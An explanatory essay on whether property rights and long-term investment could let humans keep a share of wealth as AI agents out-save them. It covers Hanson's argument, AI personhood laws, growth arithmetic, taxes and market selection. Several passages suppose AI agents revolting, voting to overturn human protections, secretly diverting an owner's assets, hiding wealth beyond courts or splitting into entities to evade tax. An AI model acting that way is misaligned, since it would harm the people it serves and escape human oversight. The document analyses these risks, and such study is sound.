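# Secure property rights and investment as a way for humans to keep a share of resources

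## The proposal and what it assumes

Secure property rights and long-term investment are one proposed way for people to keep part of the world's resources once artificial intelligence can do most work better than they can. People would own land, buildings, company shares and other assets under a law that AI systems also obey, and would live on the returns. The idea comes from economics, and the economist Robin Hanson was an early advocate. It is part of a wider debate about how humans could stay safe and prosperous alongside machines that may not share their goals.

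The difficulty starts with compound growth. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over time by acting in the world. Such agents may come to earn more than people, since they can work faster and a new copy costs little. They may also be more patient. People have to pay for childhood, old age and often a family, while an agent with no wish to consume could reinvest nearly everything it earns. Given long enough, wealth that grows at 6 per cent a year will far exceed wealth that grows at 4 per cent, whatever the two started with. If AI agents out-earn and out-save people indefinitely, the human share of all wealth will shrink towards nothing unless something stops it.

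### Hanson's retirees

Hanson gave his answer in a short 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, "Prefer Law To Values". He had just asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would want in future, and most wanted weak robots that were short-lived and easily killed. At a workshop around the same time, most of the two dozen experts present would accept powerful robots as long as they had the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the point. He argued that people who have to emigrate look for a place where others will pay for their skills, goods are cheap, and they need not fear for their lives or savings. They don't look for a country full of stupid and sickly people, or choose one by comparing answers to a survey of values.

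Hanson then argued that while robots are not vastly more capable than people, people should want them to be law-abiding and as able as possible, because able robots make good trading partners. Once robots are vastly more capable, people will have few skills to sell, and their choice will be more like choosing a country to retire in. A retiree cares much more about whether the locals respect their property than whether they value the retiree's abilities. If robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that they apply to people, Hanson concluded, human "retirement income" should buy "a comfortable if not central place" in a very rich world.

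This argument does not depend on what robots value, because a neighbour that can get what it wants only through exchanges both sides accept does little harm to anyone else. Hanson allowed exceptions. Robots might crowd the places that people like to use, as extra walkers crowd a hiking trail. Like immigrants in large numbers, they might also vote to overturn the law, or revolt if they were unhappy enough. He spent only a sentence or two on voting and revolt, but both affect whether the law survives, which is hard to treat as a minor issue if AI agents come to outnumber people.

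Readers questioned the same point. One replied that engineers who can make a robot value obedience to the law can presumably give it other values too, so there is no obvious reason to stop at the law. Another doubted that fair exchange would survive under a single dominant AI, but thought it might if many AIs competed. Hanson's later Overcoming Bias post, *Chalmers Reply #2*, in effect answers the objection about values. The philosopher David Chalmers's ideal was for people to prove that AI systems, and every system these went on to build, would have benign values. Hanson thought this would be far harder than enforcing retirement and bequest contracts, through which an older generation saves for its later years and pays the younger one to preserve old loyalties. He argued that if courts enforce such contracts simply and for everyone, later generations will hesitate to break them, for fear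 that contract law as a whole will unravel. He conceded that this might not work in every scenario. It also requires AI agents to want the wider order of contracts to last and to regard human claims as part of it.

### What an owner has

Ownership is a bundle of rights over a thing. The owner of a flat may live in it, collect rent from it, keep other people out and sell it. Different people can hold these rights of use, income, exclusion and sale. A tenant has the use of the flat and can keep strangers out, while the landlord keeps the income and the right to sell. A shareholder in a company receives dividends and can sell the shares, but cannot walk into its factory and use the machines.

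Each right in the bundle is a claim against other people, so its value depends on what happens when somebody ignores it. The shareholder holds only an entry in a register, which is worthless without a registrar who keeps it accurate, a court that would order the company to pay, and officers who would carry out the order. This dependence matters more for Hanson's retirees than for most owners today, because the retirees would have little else to rely on.

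Property rights also don't protect everything people depend on. One reader of Hanson's later post imagined 100 trillion AI entities voting to strip the oxygen from the atmosphere, because oxygen corrodes metal and feeds fires. They would subsidise oxygen for everyone who already needed it and charge newcomers the market price. This would violate no one's property rights, since nobody owned the air. The same reader added that hyperinflation could make all the old wealth disappear. That is true of wealth held in cash or bonds, even though the owners would keep legal title to it.

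### Share, level and the end of wages

An owner's share is their fraction of all wealth, and their level is the absolute amount they own. The two can move in opposite directions. If people own 80 of the world's 100 units of wealth, and a generation later own 400 of 4,000, their level has risen fivefold while their share has fallen from 80 per cent to 10. Hanson's promise of a comfortable place off-centre is about level. For food, medicine and most manufactured goods, level matters rather than share, because a richer economy can make more of them. Share matters for things that exist in a fixed quantity and go to the highest bidder, such as land in a particular city, and probably for political influence too.

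People receive income either as wages or as capital income, which means rent, interest, dividends and profits. A household with wages of 60,000 a year and savings of 60,000 that return 5 per cent has an income of 63,000, about the same as a household with no wages and 1.2 million in assets, which receives 60,000 at the same return. If AI agents drive the price of human work to zero and returns stay where they are, the first household's income falls to 3,000 a year and the second's doesn't change. What people can buy would then depend on what they own instead of on their jobs, which would hurt the many people who own very little.

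How far wages will fall is disputed. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two scholars who also favour property rights for AI, expect AI agents to keep hiring people for jobs such as maintaining data centres. Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, does not assume this. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview on the podcast AXRP, he describes a world in which people could be "pure rentiers", living on what they own while AI agents do all the work. Invested owners, meaning people or institutions that live on returns from assets rather than wages, are already in that position. The proposal is meant for a world without paid human work, so it has to work for such owners.

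### The central claim

If laws against theft, fraud and conquest are enforced, existing wealth changes hands only by consent. A patient AI agent can then increase its share only by saving more than people do, earning more, or buying from willing sellers.

When a person sells a house to an AI agent at a fair price, they swap one asset for another of equal value, and nobody's share of wealth changes. The seller's share falls if they then spend the money, or if they sold too cheaply, which is a real danger when the buyer knows more. Bad bargains aside, shares depend on returns and saving. Someone who earns the same return as everyone else and spends a small part of their wealth each year will slowly lose share, though their wealth may grow the whole time.

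Requiring an owner's consent prevents others from taking their property, but the property can still lose value. When cars replaced horses, stable owners still had their horses, but the horses were worth much less. Consent also doesn't cover new wealth, since whoever first claims an unowned resource gains share without taking anything from anyone. Taxes move wealth without each payer's consent, so the claim holds only for what is left after tax, under whatever tax law is then in force.

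Accidents can also leave property owners unprotected, because a party that damages someone's property and cannot pay has in effect taken it. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank studies this problem in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). A new AI entity costs almost nothing to create, so its owners can split one business into many entities that each hold very little money. This makes a minimum capital requirement for each entity ineffective. Many entities may also run on the same underlying model, so a single defect can cause harm through all of them at once. Victims may therefore have no one to sue who can pay, even if the law applies to everyone.

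### AI agents that are owned and AI agents that own

Whether AI wealth threatens the human share depends on who receives what the agents earn. An owned AI agent is legally a piece of equipment, so its earnings go to its owner, as a lorry's do. If people owned every AI agent, and every agent were aligned, meaning that it does what the people it serves want even when they cannot check its work, the agents' patience and skill would increase human wealth. People would own everything, as they do now, and the only dispute would be about how ownership is divided among them.

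An AI agent that owns property keeps its earnings and can reinvest them, and whatever it accumulates is not part of the human share. Assadi would give AI systems the right to refuse work, demand wages, make contracts, and hold any kind of property a human can. His reason is that AI agents with their own property would be reluctant to undermine property in general. He would limit these rights to systems whose goals persist across situations, and he does not think they make sense for models such as Claude Opus 4.5. People could still own land, the companies that make AI, and the suppliers of data and computing power, or as he puts it, "basically anything except AI".

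If AI agents keep their wages, a large part of the new wealth that AI creates does not reach the investors who paid for the data centres and the training. This is called value leakage, which means that new wealth goes to new owners, such as independent AI agents, instead of to those who supplied the capital. An investor who buys shares in AI companies because they believe AI will enrich the world is betting, among other things, that the agents will stay owned.

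In an awkward case between the two, a person owns an agent on paper but has no idea what it is doing with the money. Legal debate about AI ownership mostly concerns title, but an unaligned agent can steer the assets towards its own ends for years without the title changing hands.

### The law in late 2026

To own anything, an entity needs legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and bear duties. Human beings have it as natural persons, and companies have a narrower version as juristic persons. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) trace the idea of a juristic person to Pope Innocent IV, whose commentary of 1250 explained how a monastery could have rights although it had no soul. AI systems have neither kind of personhood in the United States, and four states have passed laws against granting it.

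In July 2022, Idaho became the first state to deny AI legal personhood, with a law that also denies it to animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment, according to the law review article *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. North Dakota followed in April 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023). In 2024, Utah barred courts and government bodies from recognising an AI system as a legal person, Fox News reported. In April 2026, Tennessee excluded artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, computer hardware and any type of machine from the definition of "person" in its state code, according to a summary by the legislative tracker FastDemocracy.

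More such laws may follow. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts bills in twelve states since 2022, including the four that became law. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). In September, James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that a Kentucky legislator was preparing another. The laws already in force use broad terms to bar AI from holding rights, while bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin mention property explicitly, as AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* notes. Ohio's bill would also bar AI systems from leading a business, marrying or bearing liability, according to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, which Strohacker (2025) wrote for the state's legislators.

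The Forum survey found that sponsors were mostly motivated by religious belief, child safety and a wish to keep humans answerable for harm, rather than by the distribution of wealth. The survey also raises the argument that personhood could let AI systems accumulate resources lawfully, but takes no firm side on it. The Regulatory Review objects that the laws close the question permanently. That seems too strong, because a later legislature can repeal any of them by an ordinary vote, so a family or foundation planning for fifty years should not count on them.

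A ban on personhood does not stop an AI agent from running a company, which is already a legal person. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Luna, an AI agent that has managed a shop in San Francisco since April 2026, setting prices, ordering stock and hiring staff. Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, may go further. In July its Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, who founded the compliance software firm Norm Ai, proposed a new kind of firm called the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. Nay had argued in *Science* in 2023 that nothing in several states' law clearly prevents an AI from operating a company without a human in charge. But Patibanda-Sanchez told a state commission that an AI agent probably could not set up a limited liability company in Delaware, because the rules require humans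 to take some of the steps, Government Technology reported.

Under the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, an AIC would have an AI agent as its manager and exactly one member, who must be a living person or an ordinary Delaware company, partnership or trust. The AIC would hold the property, and the member would have the right to the profits. The agent would own nothing and would count as a "person" only in its role as manager. One AIC could not be the member of another, which rules out the simplest chain of companies with no human at the end. But that clause covers only direct membership, so another rule would be needed to stop a chain with an ordinary company in the middle.

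AICs would exist only in a supervised 30-month trial, and applicants would have to swear that they can shut their agent down. The member would not be liable for the AIC's debts unless the member left it short of capital or used it for fraud or a wilful breach of the law. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* (2026) notes that the proposal comes from the official who would run the scheme and the founder of the firm building it. On 26 October the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). By 19 November nobody had introduced the bill.

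Argentina's government has a bill, not yet law as of late September, for what it calls non-human corporations. Stanciuc's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) reports that the bill would still require a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. Experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) nonetheless called it an unprecedented leap into the void.

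An AI agent can control cryptocurrency without having legal title to it. Anyone who knows a wallet's private key, a secret number, can move the money in it, and the transfer involves no check that the holder is human. An agent with a key can therefore keep and spend wealth that no court regards as its own. Quinn notes that several states also recognise businesses governed by blockchain software. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, warn that without a lawful home, AI commerce will move to "anonymous infrastructure beyond the reach of any court". They have an interest in saying so, but the risk is real, and an agent that kept its savings there would be outside the common law that Hanson's argument needs. Hoel and Aguirre are more worried about giving AI businesses legal status. They regard companies run only by machines as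 a slippery slope towards human disempowerment, and want the law to keep natural persons in control of every AI system.

### Six questions about any stake

On paper, then, people still own everything, and AI agents manage a little of it. Whether a particular owner, say a pensioner, a foundation or a state fund, can keep a stake as that changes depends on conditions that Hanson's argument mostly takes for granted. Someone judging the case would begin with what the owner controls and move outwards:

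1. Does the owner save enough? A perfect law does nothing for a person who spends their wealth faster than it grows, and even modest spending costs share against agents that spend almost nothing.
2. Does the owner hold the right things? A secure title to an asset that nobody wants any more is worth very little, and AI may change which assets those are.
3. Are the managers honest? An owner who cannot follow what the managers do, whether these are people or AI agents, may keep the title and lose the money.
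4. Do more powerful neighbours have a reason to respect the claim? They might otherwise turn to expropriation, which means taking property without the owner's consent and without full payment, by force or by changing the law.
5. Will the owner get part of what is still unowned? If most future wealth lies in resources that nobody has claimed, in space for example, then keeping all of today's property could still leave people with a tiny share.
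6. Can the owner keep some influence over the law? Legislators and judges decide what counts as property, who can hold it and how heavily to tax it, and they can change their minds long after the owner has stopped being useful to anyone.

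## Calculating how an invested owner's share changes

An invested owner keeps their share of total wealth only if their wealth grows at least as fast as everyone else's. That wealth grows each year by the return on their assets, minus the fraction of it that they spend or pay in tax. Someone who earns 5 per cent and spends 3 per cent gets 2 per cent richer a year, so their share falls if everyone else's wealth grows faster than that.

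### The growth gap

Let H be all human wealth and A all the wealth that AI agents own. If each grows at a steady rate, then after t years H has multiplied by exp(human growth rate × t) and A by exp(AI growth rate × t), where exp is the exponential function, the usual way to write continuous compounding. Dividing one by the other gives the rule:

H/A after t years = H/A today × exp(−gap × t)

The growth gap is the AI growth rate minus the human one, written as a decimal, so 3 per cent is 0.03. If both sides earn the same return, the return cancels out and the gap is the difference between their spending rates. If they also spend the same fraction of their wealth, the gap is zero and their shares stay constant, however fast the economy grows and however unequal the shares were at the start.

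Suppose people start with 99 per cent of all wealth, so the ratio of their wealth to the rest is 99 to 1. Their share falls to half when that ratio reaches 1. The time this takes is the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6, divided by the gap between the two growth rates.

| Growth gap per year | Human share after 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years | Years until the share is half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
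| 0.1% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98.8% | about 4,600 |
| 1% | 98.4% | 97.3% | 93.1% | about 460 |
| 5% | 89.0% | 40.0% | 0.4% | about 92 |

The decline starts slowly. With a gap of 5 per cent, people's share falls by about half a percentage point in the first ten years, which an owner could easily miss in the statistics. By the time their share is down to half, it is falling by more than a point every year. Even if AI agents began with 0.01 per cent of all wealth instead of 1 per cent, people's share would take only twice as long to fall to half.

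In an extreme version of this result from growth theory, the most patient household ends up owning all the capital. Frank Ramsey conjectured this, and Mitra and Sorger proved it for a simple economy without borrowing in *On Ramsey's conjecture*. Their proof shows that it happens in "some finite time", which could mean forty years or forty thousand, but anyone making plans needs to know the speed. With a gap of 1 per cent, the human share would still be 98.7 per cent after thirty years, so a pensioner with that long to live could ignore the gap. After five centuries the share would be 40 per cent, which matters to a foundation that is supposed to last that long.

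Ramsey's result has exceptions. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin find that less patient owners can also hold on to some capital in a model where new people keep arriving with no wealth. But that model still includes human labour, so it gives people who have only their assets little reason to expect the same.

Compounding has not left a few thrifty families owning everything, and *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives part of the reason. A worker can use only so many machines, so when savers accumulate capital faster than the number of workers grows, each extra machine earns less and each worker earns more. Some of the benefit of saving therefore goes to people who own nothing. Once machines can also do the workers' jobs, extra machines stay useful and this correction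 stops. Inequality would then settle at some very high level if everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax and suffered no shocks to their wealth. Otherwise it would keep widening. The essay is mostly about rich and poor people, but the same logic applies to people and AI agents.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reaches a gloomier conclusion about the human share. It describes a "dual human–TAI economy", where TAI is AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. The AI respects human property and both sides accumulate machines, yet the human share still gradually vanishes. But the framework deliberately leaves saving behaviour unspecified. The share vanishes because people keep running a "relatively stagnant" economy of their own, with human work and perhaps some AI tools,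 and have no part in the booming economy beside it. An owner who held the same kinds of assets as the AI agents would not fall behind for that reason. The paper also gives no rate of decline, so the human share could take centuries to become small.

### Would anyone save for ever?

If returns are equal, the gap can be no larger than the human spending rate, and it gets that large only if AI agents spend nothing. People rarely do that. In June 2026, Patel interviewed Trammell and another economist, Alex Imas, and pressed them on whether some people or AIs might value wealth for its own sake.

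Trammell compared two equally rich people, one who wants a human therapist and one who is happy with an AI. This difference in taste need not affect how much either of them saves. Saving depends on whether a person eventually has so much capital that more is of little use to them. Somebody who wants to explore the universe, or to turn their own head into a "galaxy brain", may never reach that point. That person saves more and, in the long run, has most of the wealth.

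Patel argued from selection that a few agents with an unlimited appetite for resources would be enough, because whatever grows fastest becomes the largest part of the economy. He mentioned the von Neumann probe, a hypothetical spacecraft that can always use another solar system because it builds copies of itself from the material of each one it reaches.

Imas doubted that many people are like this. He said tycoons have generally wanted the admiration of their peers, and ended up buying things and founding libraries. He also expected that if most people had as much capital as they wanted, returns would fall and the rich would spend more. But he accepted that Patel would be right about anyone who wants to accumulate wealth for its own sake, and he had no answer to the argument that a few such people might be enough. Trammell thought such people already exist but haven't taken over because of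 "dissipation shocks", his term for what happens when they die and their children squander the money or their foundations spend it.

An AI agent need not die or have children, so the main thing that has broken up large fortunes might not apply to it. It also need not love money to keep saving. Trammell pointed out that people also save to gain political or religious influence, and that rivals then have to save more because the other side does. A utilitarian might save in order to create enormous numbers of happy beings later. These arguments describe what could happen, and the evidence for them is a few examples of billionaires who leave their wealth in company shares. Nobody has shown that AI agents will want to accumulate without limit. But a small number of agents that did would be enough to shrink other owners' shares, so a cautious owner should assume an AI spending rate close to zero.

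### Getting richer while losing share

Human wealth grows whenever its return is higher than the rate at which people spend it, whatever AI agents do. Suppose both sides earn 5 per cent a year, people spend 4 per cent of their wealth each year and AI agents spend nothing. Human wealth then grows by 1 per cent a year and AI wealth by 5 per cent, so the human share falls from 99 per cent to half in about 115 years, even though human wealth more than triples. If people spent 5 per cent instead, their wealth would stay constant. American charitable foundations are close to that spending rate today, since the law generally requires them to spend 5 per cent of their assets a year.

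The return has to be measured in things the owner wants to buy. Trammell gave Patel the example of a robot that can turn itself into a hundred robots within a year. That is an interest rate of about 10,000 per cent when measured in robots. But the number of ballerinas has not changed, so an owner who mostly wants to go to the ballet is hardly any richer.

Fast growth helps a great deal if an owner's needs are modest. Suppose a person has 1 million and spends 40,000 a year after inflation, while an AI agent starts with the same sum and spends nothing. At a 5 per cent return, the person needs 800,000 to pay for that spending for ever, which leaves 200,000 to compound. At 30 per cent, the person needs only about 133,000, which leaves 867,000. The person's wealth eventually falls to a fifth of the agent's at 5 per cent, and to 87 per cent of it at 30 per cent. It falls no further because the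 fixed spending becomes an ever smaller fraction of the person's growing wealth. After ten years at 30 per cent, the person has 17.5 million and spends about a quarter of 1 per cent of it a year.

Compared with an agent that spends nothing, an owner loses the present value of everything the owner will ever spend. This loss is small if the owner's tastes stay the same, but large if spending grows along with wealth, as it usually does when people get richer. If spending keeps pace with wealth, the owner's wealth always grows more slowly than the agent's, and the owner's share keeps falling towards zero.

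Trammell also told Patel that when returns are very high, "a little bit of savings" buys a lot of consumption the following year. That would help people with small savings, but not the many who have none.

### Machines and land

So far, an owner who wants to maintain their share has had to reinvest. Some assets don't require reinvestment, because nobody can make more of them.

In this example, one person owns a tenth of the world's land and another owns a tenth of its machines. Both spend all their income after paying for repairs. Everyone else reinvests, and the total stock of machines grows by 5 per cent a year. After fifty years, the landowner still has a tenth of the land. The machine owner has as many machines as before, but they are now only about 0.9 per cent of the total. The machine owner's share fell because other people built more machines, even though nobody took any away.

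The landowner's good fortune fits the rule about the growth gap. If the economy grows by 3 per cent a year and the value of land stays in the same proportion to it, the price of land also rises by 3 per cent. Land that pays 2 per cent in rent then has a total return of 5 per cent. An owner who spends only the rent saves the 3 per cent rise in price without noticing. A machine owner who earned 5 per cent and spent only 2 per cent would do equally well, but would have to use the rest to buy new machines every year.

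An owner who keeps a constant fraction of the land may still see their share of all wealth change, because land can become more or less important. Owners of land and other natural resources now receive about 5 per cent of the world's income, according to Trammell, so a tenth of those resources brings in about half of 1 per cent. Trammell expects natural resources' share of income to rise, presumably to 100 per cent, if the economy approaches the limits of technology and covers the world with solar panels and robot factories. A tenth of the resources would then bring in a tenth of all income. But he thinks this may be a long way off, and the share could stay at 5 per cent or fall for many decades first.

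Many assets are easier to reproduce than land but harder to reproduce than things anyone can copy. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, AI software can spread to all available hardware almost at once. So once AI can do every task, software's share of total income shrinks towards zero, and nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots. Factories can make more computers and robots, but not instantly.

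The finite supply of materials and places to build also limits how long dilution can go on. Suppose people start with 99 per cent of all wealth and spend 5 per cent of theirs each year, while AI agents earn the same return, spend nothing, and can multiply their wealth a million times before materials and places to build run out. At a 5 per cent return, the expansion lasts about 276 years and human wealth doesn't grow, so the human share falls to about a hundredth of 1 per cent. At 30 per cent, the expansion lasts 46 years and people still have about 91 per cent. At 100 per cent, it lasts 14 years and they have 98 per cent. AI wealth grows 5 percentage points a year faster than human wealth in all three cases, but a higher return ends the expansion sooner, so people spend for fewer years.

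Once nothing more can be built, AI agents that save all their income can invest it only in existing assets. If people refuse to sell, the agents bid up prices but ownership shares don't change. People could then spend all the rent they receive and keep their stake indefinitely. But they would have to turn down larger and larger offers, and anyone who sold and spent the proceeds would permanently lose that part of their stake. Shares could change again if new territory became available or if a property tax forced owners to sell.

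### A tenth for the long run

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) whether people could keep their influence over the distant future if some AI systems had goals of their own. The assumption is that people can copy any method an unaligned AI uses to gain long-run influence, and so gain influence in proportion to their resources. Saving instead of spending is one of the easier methods to copy.

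People also want things other than long-run influence. In Christiano's example, they have 99 per cent of all resources but devote only a tenth of them to the long run, while the AI devotes everything it has. Out of every 100 units of resources, people therefore devote 9.9 to the long run and the AI devotes 1, so people end up with about 90 per cent of the influence. He regarded this as a one-time advantage for the AI that would not change how the two compete afterwards.

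People who spend nine-tenths of their wealth on themselves, counting all future spending at its value today, leave a tenth to compound on equal terms with the AI's wealth. The loss happens only once if nobody spends that tenth. But if each generation spends nine-tenths of what it inherits, human wealth falls from 99 times the AI's to 9.9 times, then to 0.99 and then to 0.099. The human share of the total is about half after the second generation and 9 per cent after the third. Keeping the loss to a single generation therefore requires some way of binding the heirs, such as a trust whose beneficiaries cannot spend the capital.

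Wei Dai, commenting under the post, thought even a one-time loss could be serious. If people would decide on reflection that they should have cared more about the long term, giving the AI a head start could waste much of the universe's potential. Christiano replied that he was also worried about people who neglect the distant future. He was especially concerned that they might give resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, which would do more damage than spending the money.

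### Taxing the savers

Christiano also remarked that a majority could regain the advantage, for instance by taxing savers. A one-off tax would have to be drastic. If people held 9.9 units and the AI agents held 1, people would have to take 89 per cent of everything the AI agents had saved to get back to a 99 per cent share. It would be hard to call that a tax rather than expropriation, and a law that allowed it would not give other owners much security either.

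A yearly tax on AI wealth can hold people's share steady at a low rate and still take most of the AI agents' income. Suppose again that people and AI agents both earn 5 per cent a year on their wealth, people spend 3 per cent of theirs and AI agents spend nothing. If people start with 99 per cent of all wealth, a yearly tax of 2.97 per cent on AI wealth holds their share steady, provided they receive and reinvest the proceeds. Both sides' wealth then grows by 2.03 per cent a year. The tax takes about three-fifths of the AI agents' income, but at a return of 30 per cent the same rate would take only about a tenth.

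The table starts from 100 units of wealth and assumes that the tax doesn't change how much anyone saves.

| | People, no tax | AI agents, no tax | People, with tax | AI agents, with tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 99 | 1 | 99 | 1 |
| After 100 years | 732 | 148 | 754 | 8 |
| After 200 years | 5,405 | 22,026 | 5,739 | 58 |

Christiano is right that a tax can hold people's share steady. At first the tax doesn't slow growth, because it moves money from one set of investments to another. Over time it does, because without it the heavy savers would become a larger part of the economy and pull the growth rate up from 2 per cent towards 5. With the tax, growth stays at 2.03 per cent, and the world is about 13 per cent poorer after a century than it would be without the tax, and 79 per cent poorer after two. People are only 3 per cent richer after a century, and 6 per cent richer after two.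 The tax keeps their share up almost entirely by limiting AI agents' wealth. That may be worthwhile for someone who cares about political influence or beachfront land, but someone who mainly wants a comfortable income would hardly notice the benefit.

The true cost may be higher, because AI agents may respond by saving less. Trammell notes that a lower saving rate would reduce the growth rate itself once capital drives growth, which it does not today. A flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, avoids this problem because it doesn't penalise anyone for delaying consumption. But Trammell finds that capital still ends up completely concentrated under such a tax, because an agent that never consumes never pays it.

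Trammell also suggests making every individual spend some minimum fraction of their wealth, as foundations already must. If the state confiscates whatever they should have spent but didn't, this amounts to a 100 per cent tax on saving above a certain level. In the example, a 3 per cent minimum that also covered AI agents would close the gap by cutting the agents' growth from 5 per cent to 2. Trammell mentions that people could easily get round the rule by "spending" the money on something close to investment, such as research, and an AI agent could probably describe most of its plans that way.

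A progressive tax charges a higher rate on larger incomes. Sarte (1997), in *Progressive taxation and income inequality in dynamic competitive equilibrium*, showed that such a tax can keep the most patient savers from ending up with all the income. As patient savers get richer, they pay more tax on each extra pound they earn, until saving more is no longer worthwhile. This relies on the tax office knowing which entities belong to the same owner. Otherwise, one rich agent could divide its savings among thousands of new entities, each poor enough to pay the lowest rate.

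AI agents could also move their capital to other countries. Trammell imagines an investor with equal amounts in two countries who sends all new investment to the one with the lower tax. The lower-tax country would have twice as much capital as the other after around a decade at a 5 per cent return, or within a year at 100 per cent. The fast growth that makes a steady tax such a small fraction of income would therefore also make the tax easy to escape, unless nearly every country imposed it.

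A tax of this kind would have to continue for as long as AI agents went on saving, because the gap comes back in the year the tax stops. People would have to keep the power to levy it for all that time. An agent that pays three-fifths of its income to people, under a law that doesn't tax people the same way, has a reason to want the law changed.

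## Choosing investments when the form of capital is changing

An owner who saves enough can still lose share by earning a lower return than everyone else. People who invest alongside AI agents are at a disadvantage, because the agents will probably know more about which companies, chips and sites are about to become valuable. The simplest response is to hold the market portfolio, meaning every asset in proportion to its total value, which doesn't require predicting which assets will do well. That portfolio earns the average return before costs, but nobody can buy a share of every asset in it.

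### An average return without any skill

In *The Arithmetic of Active Management*, the financial economist William Sharpe (1991) used simple arithmetic to prove that active investors as a group earn less than passive investors after costs. He called investors passive if they hold every security in a market in the market's own proportions, so that a company worth 3 per cent of the market makes up 3 per cent of their portfolio. Everyone else is active. Before costs, passive investors earn the market return. That return is also the average across both groups, weighted by their money, so active investors as a group must earn the same before costs. But they pay more for research and trading.

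The same arithmetic shows that when AI agents beat the market, their extra return comes entirely from other active investors. Suppose a market worth 100 returns 10 per cent, and passive owners hold 40, AI agents 30 and human stock-pickers 30. The passive owners earn 4, which leaves 6 for the rest. If the AI agents choose well enough to earn 14 per cent, or 4.2, the stock-pickers get the remaining 1.8, a return of 6 per cent. The passive owners would still earn 10 per cent even if the agents were much better at forecasting.

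Sharpe warned that some funds sold as passive hold only a sample of the market or charge as much as active managers. Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, raised the deeper objection that Sharpe's proof assumes the market never changes. Companies issue new shares and buy back old ones, and index providers revise their lists, so even passive investors have to trade regularly, and the people they trade with may know more than they do. This probably matters most when large new companies keep entering the market.

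Sharpe's proof also works for any market an investor chooses, such as the 500 companies in the Standard & Poor's index. Someone who holds all 500 earns their average return, which may be well below the average return on all the world's wealth.

### Patience and accurate beliefs

The economic theory of market selection studies who ends up with the wealth when investors disagree about the future. Its main results are for complete markets, in which investors can buy contracts that pay out on any event that could matter. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, found that when investors in such a market are equally patient and some forecast correctly, only those with correct forecasts survive in the long run. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result and found that survival depends only on patience and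 beliefs, not on appetite for risk. Investors sell claims on outcomes they think unlikely and buy claims on outcomes they think likely, so those with bad forecasts keep selling the claims that turn out to pay.

For the simple case in which the odds are the same every year, Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, give each investor a survival index:

survival index = ln(discount factor) − forecasting error

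The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures patience. With the preferences assumed in the worked example, an investor with a discount factor of 0.96 spends 4 per cent of their wealth each year. The forecasting error is the sum, over all outcomes, of the true probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the believed one. It is zero for someone whose beliefs are correct. An investor whose index is lower than another investor's eventually vanishes, meaning that their consumption falls towards zero. The index is similar to the growth gap in the previous section, but it also includes bad forecasting as a reason investors fall behind.

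Suppose that each year either chip makers or power companies do better, with even odds, but one investor believes chip makers have a 60 per cent chance. This investor puts 60 per cent of their savings on chip makers and the rest on power companies, while a correct forecaster splits their savings equally. The mistaken investor's wealth grows 1.2 times as much as the correct forecaster's in a year when chip makers do better, and 0.8 times as much when power companies do. After one year of each, the mistaken investor has fallen 4 per cent behind (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96). The formula gives the same result, expressed as a forecasting error of 0.0204 a year. Being wrong by ten percentage points about an even bet costs about as much as spending another 2 per cent of one's wealth every year.

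An investor with no opinion about which side will win can rely on market prices. In this model, the price of a claim that pays 1 if chip makers win is the average of everyone's beliefs, weighted by wealth. If the claim costs 0.58, the investor puts 58 per cent of their savings on chip makers and receives the same amount whoever wins. Their share cannot change as long as they spend no more than others do. The table follows three owners who spend the same fraction of their wealth, on the assumption that each side wins half the time.

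| Owner | Share today | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who accepts market prices | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Person who believes 60% | 50% | 24% | 5% |
| AI agent with the correct forecast | 10% | 36% | 55% |

At the start, the person who accepts market prices also has the wrong odds, since the price is 0.58 and the true probability is 0.50. But they have made no bet that anyone else can win. As the AI agent gets richer, its forecasts count for more in the price, so the person's odds become more accurate without any effort.

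*The Wisdom of the Crowd in Dynamic Economies* (Dindo and Massari, 2019) models investors who combine their own views with the market's. If investors with opposite biases give the market's view enough weight, prices become more accurate than the most accurate of them would be alone. Some investors must still make their own forecasts, though. The model excludes the case where everyone copies the price, because then nothing determines the price. That case seems unlikely to arise if many AI agents invest based on their own views.

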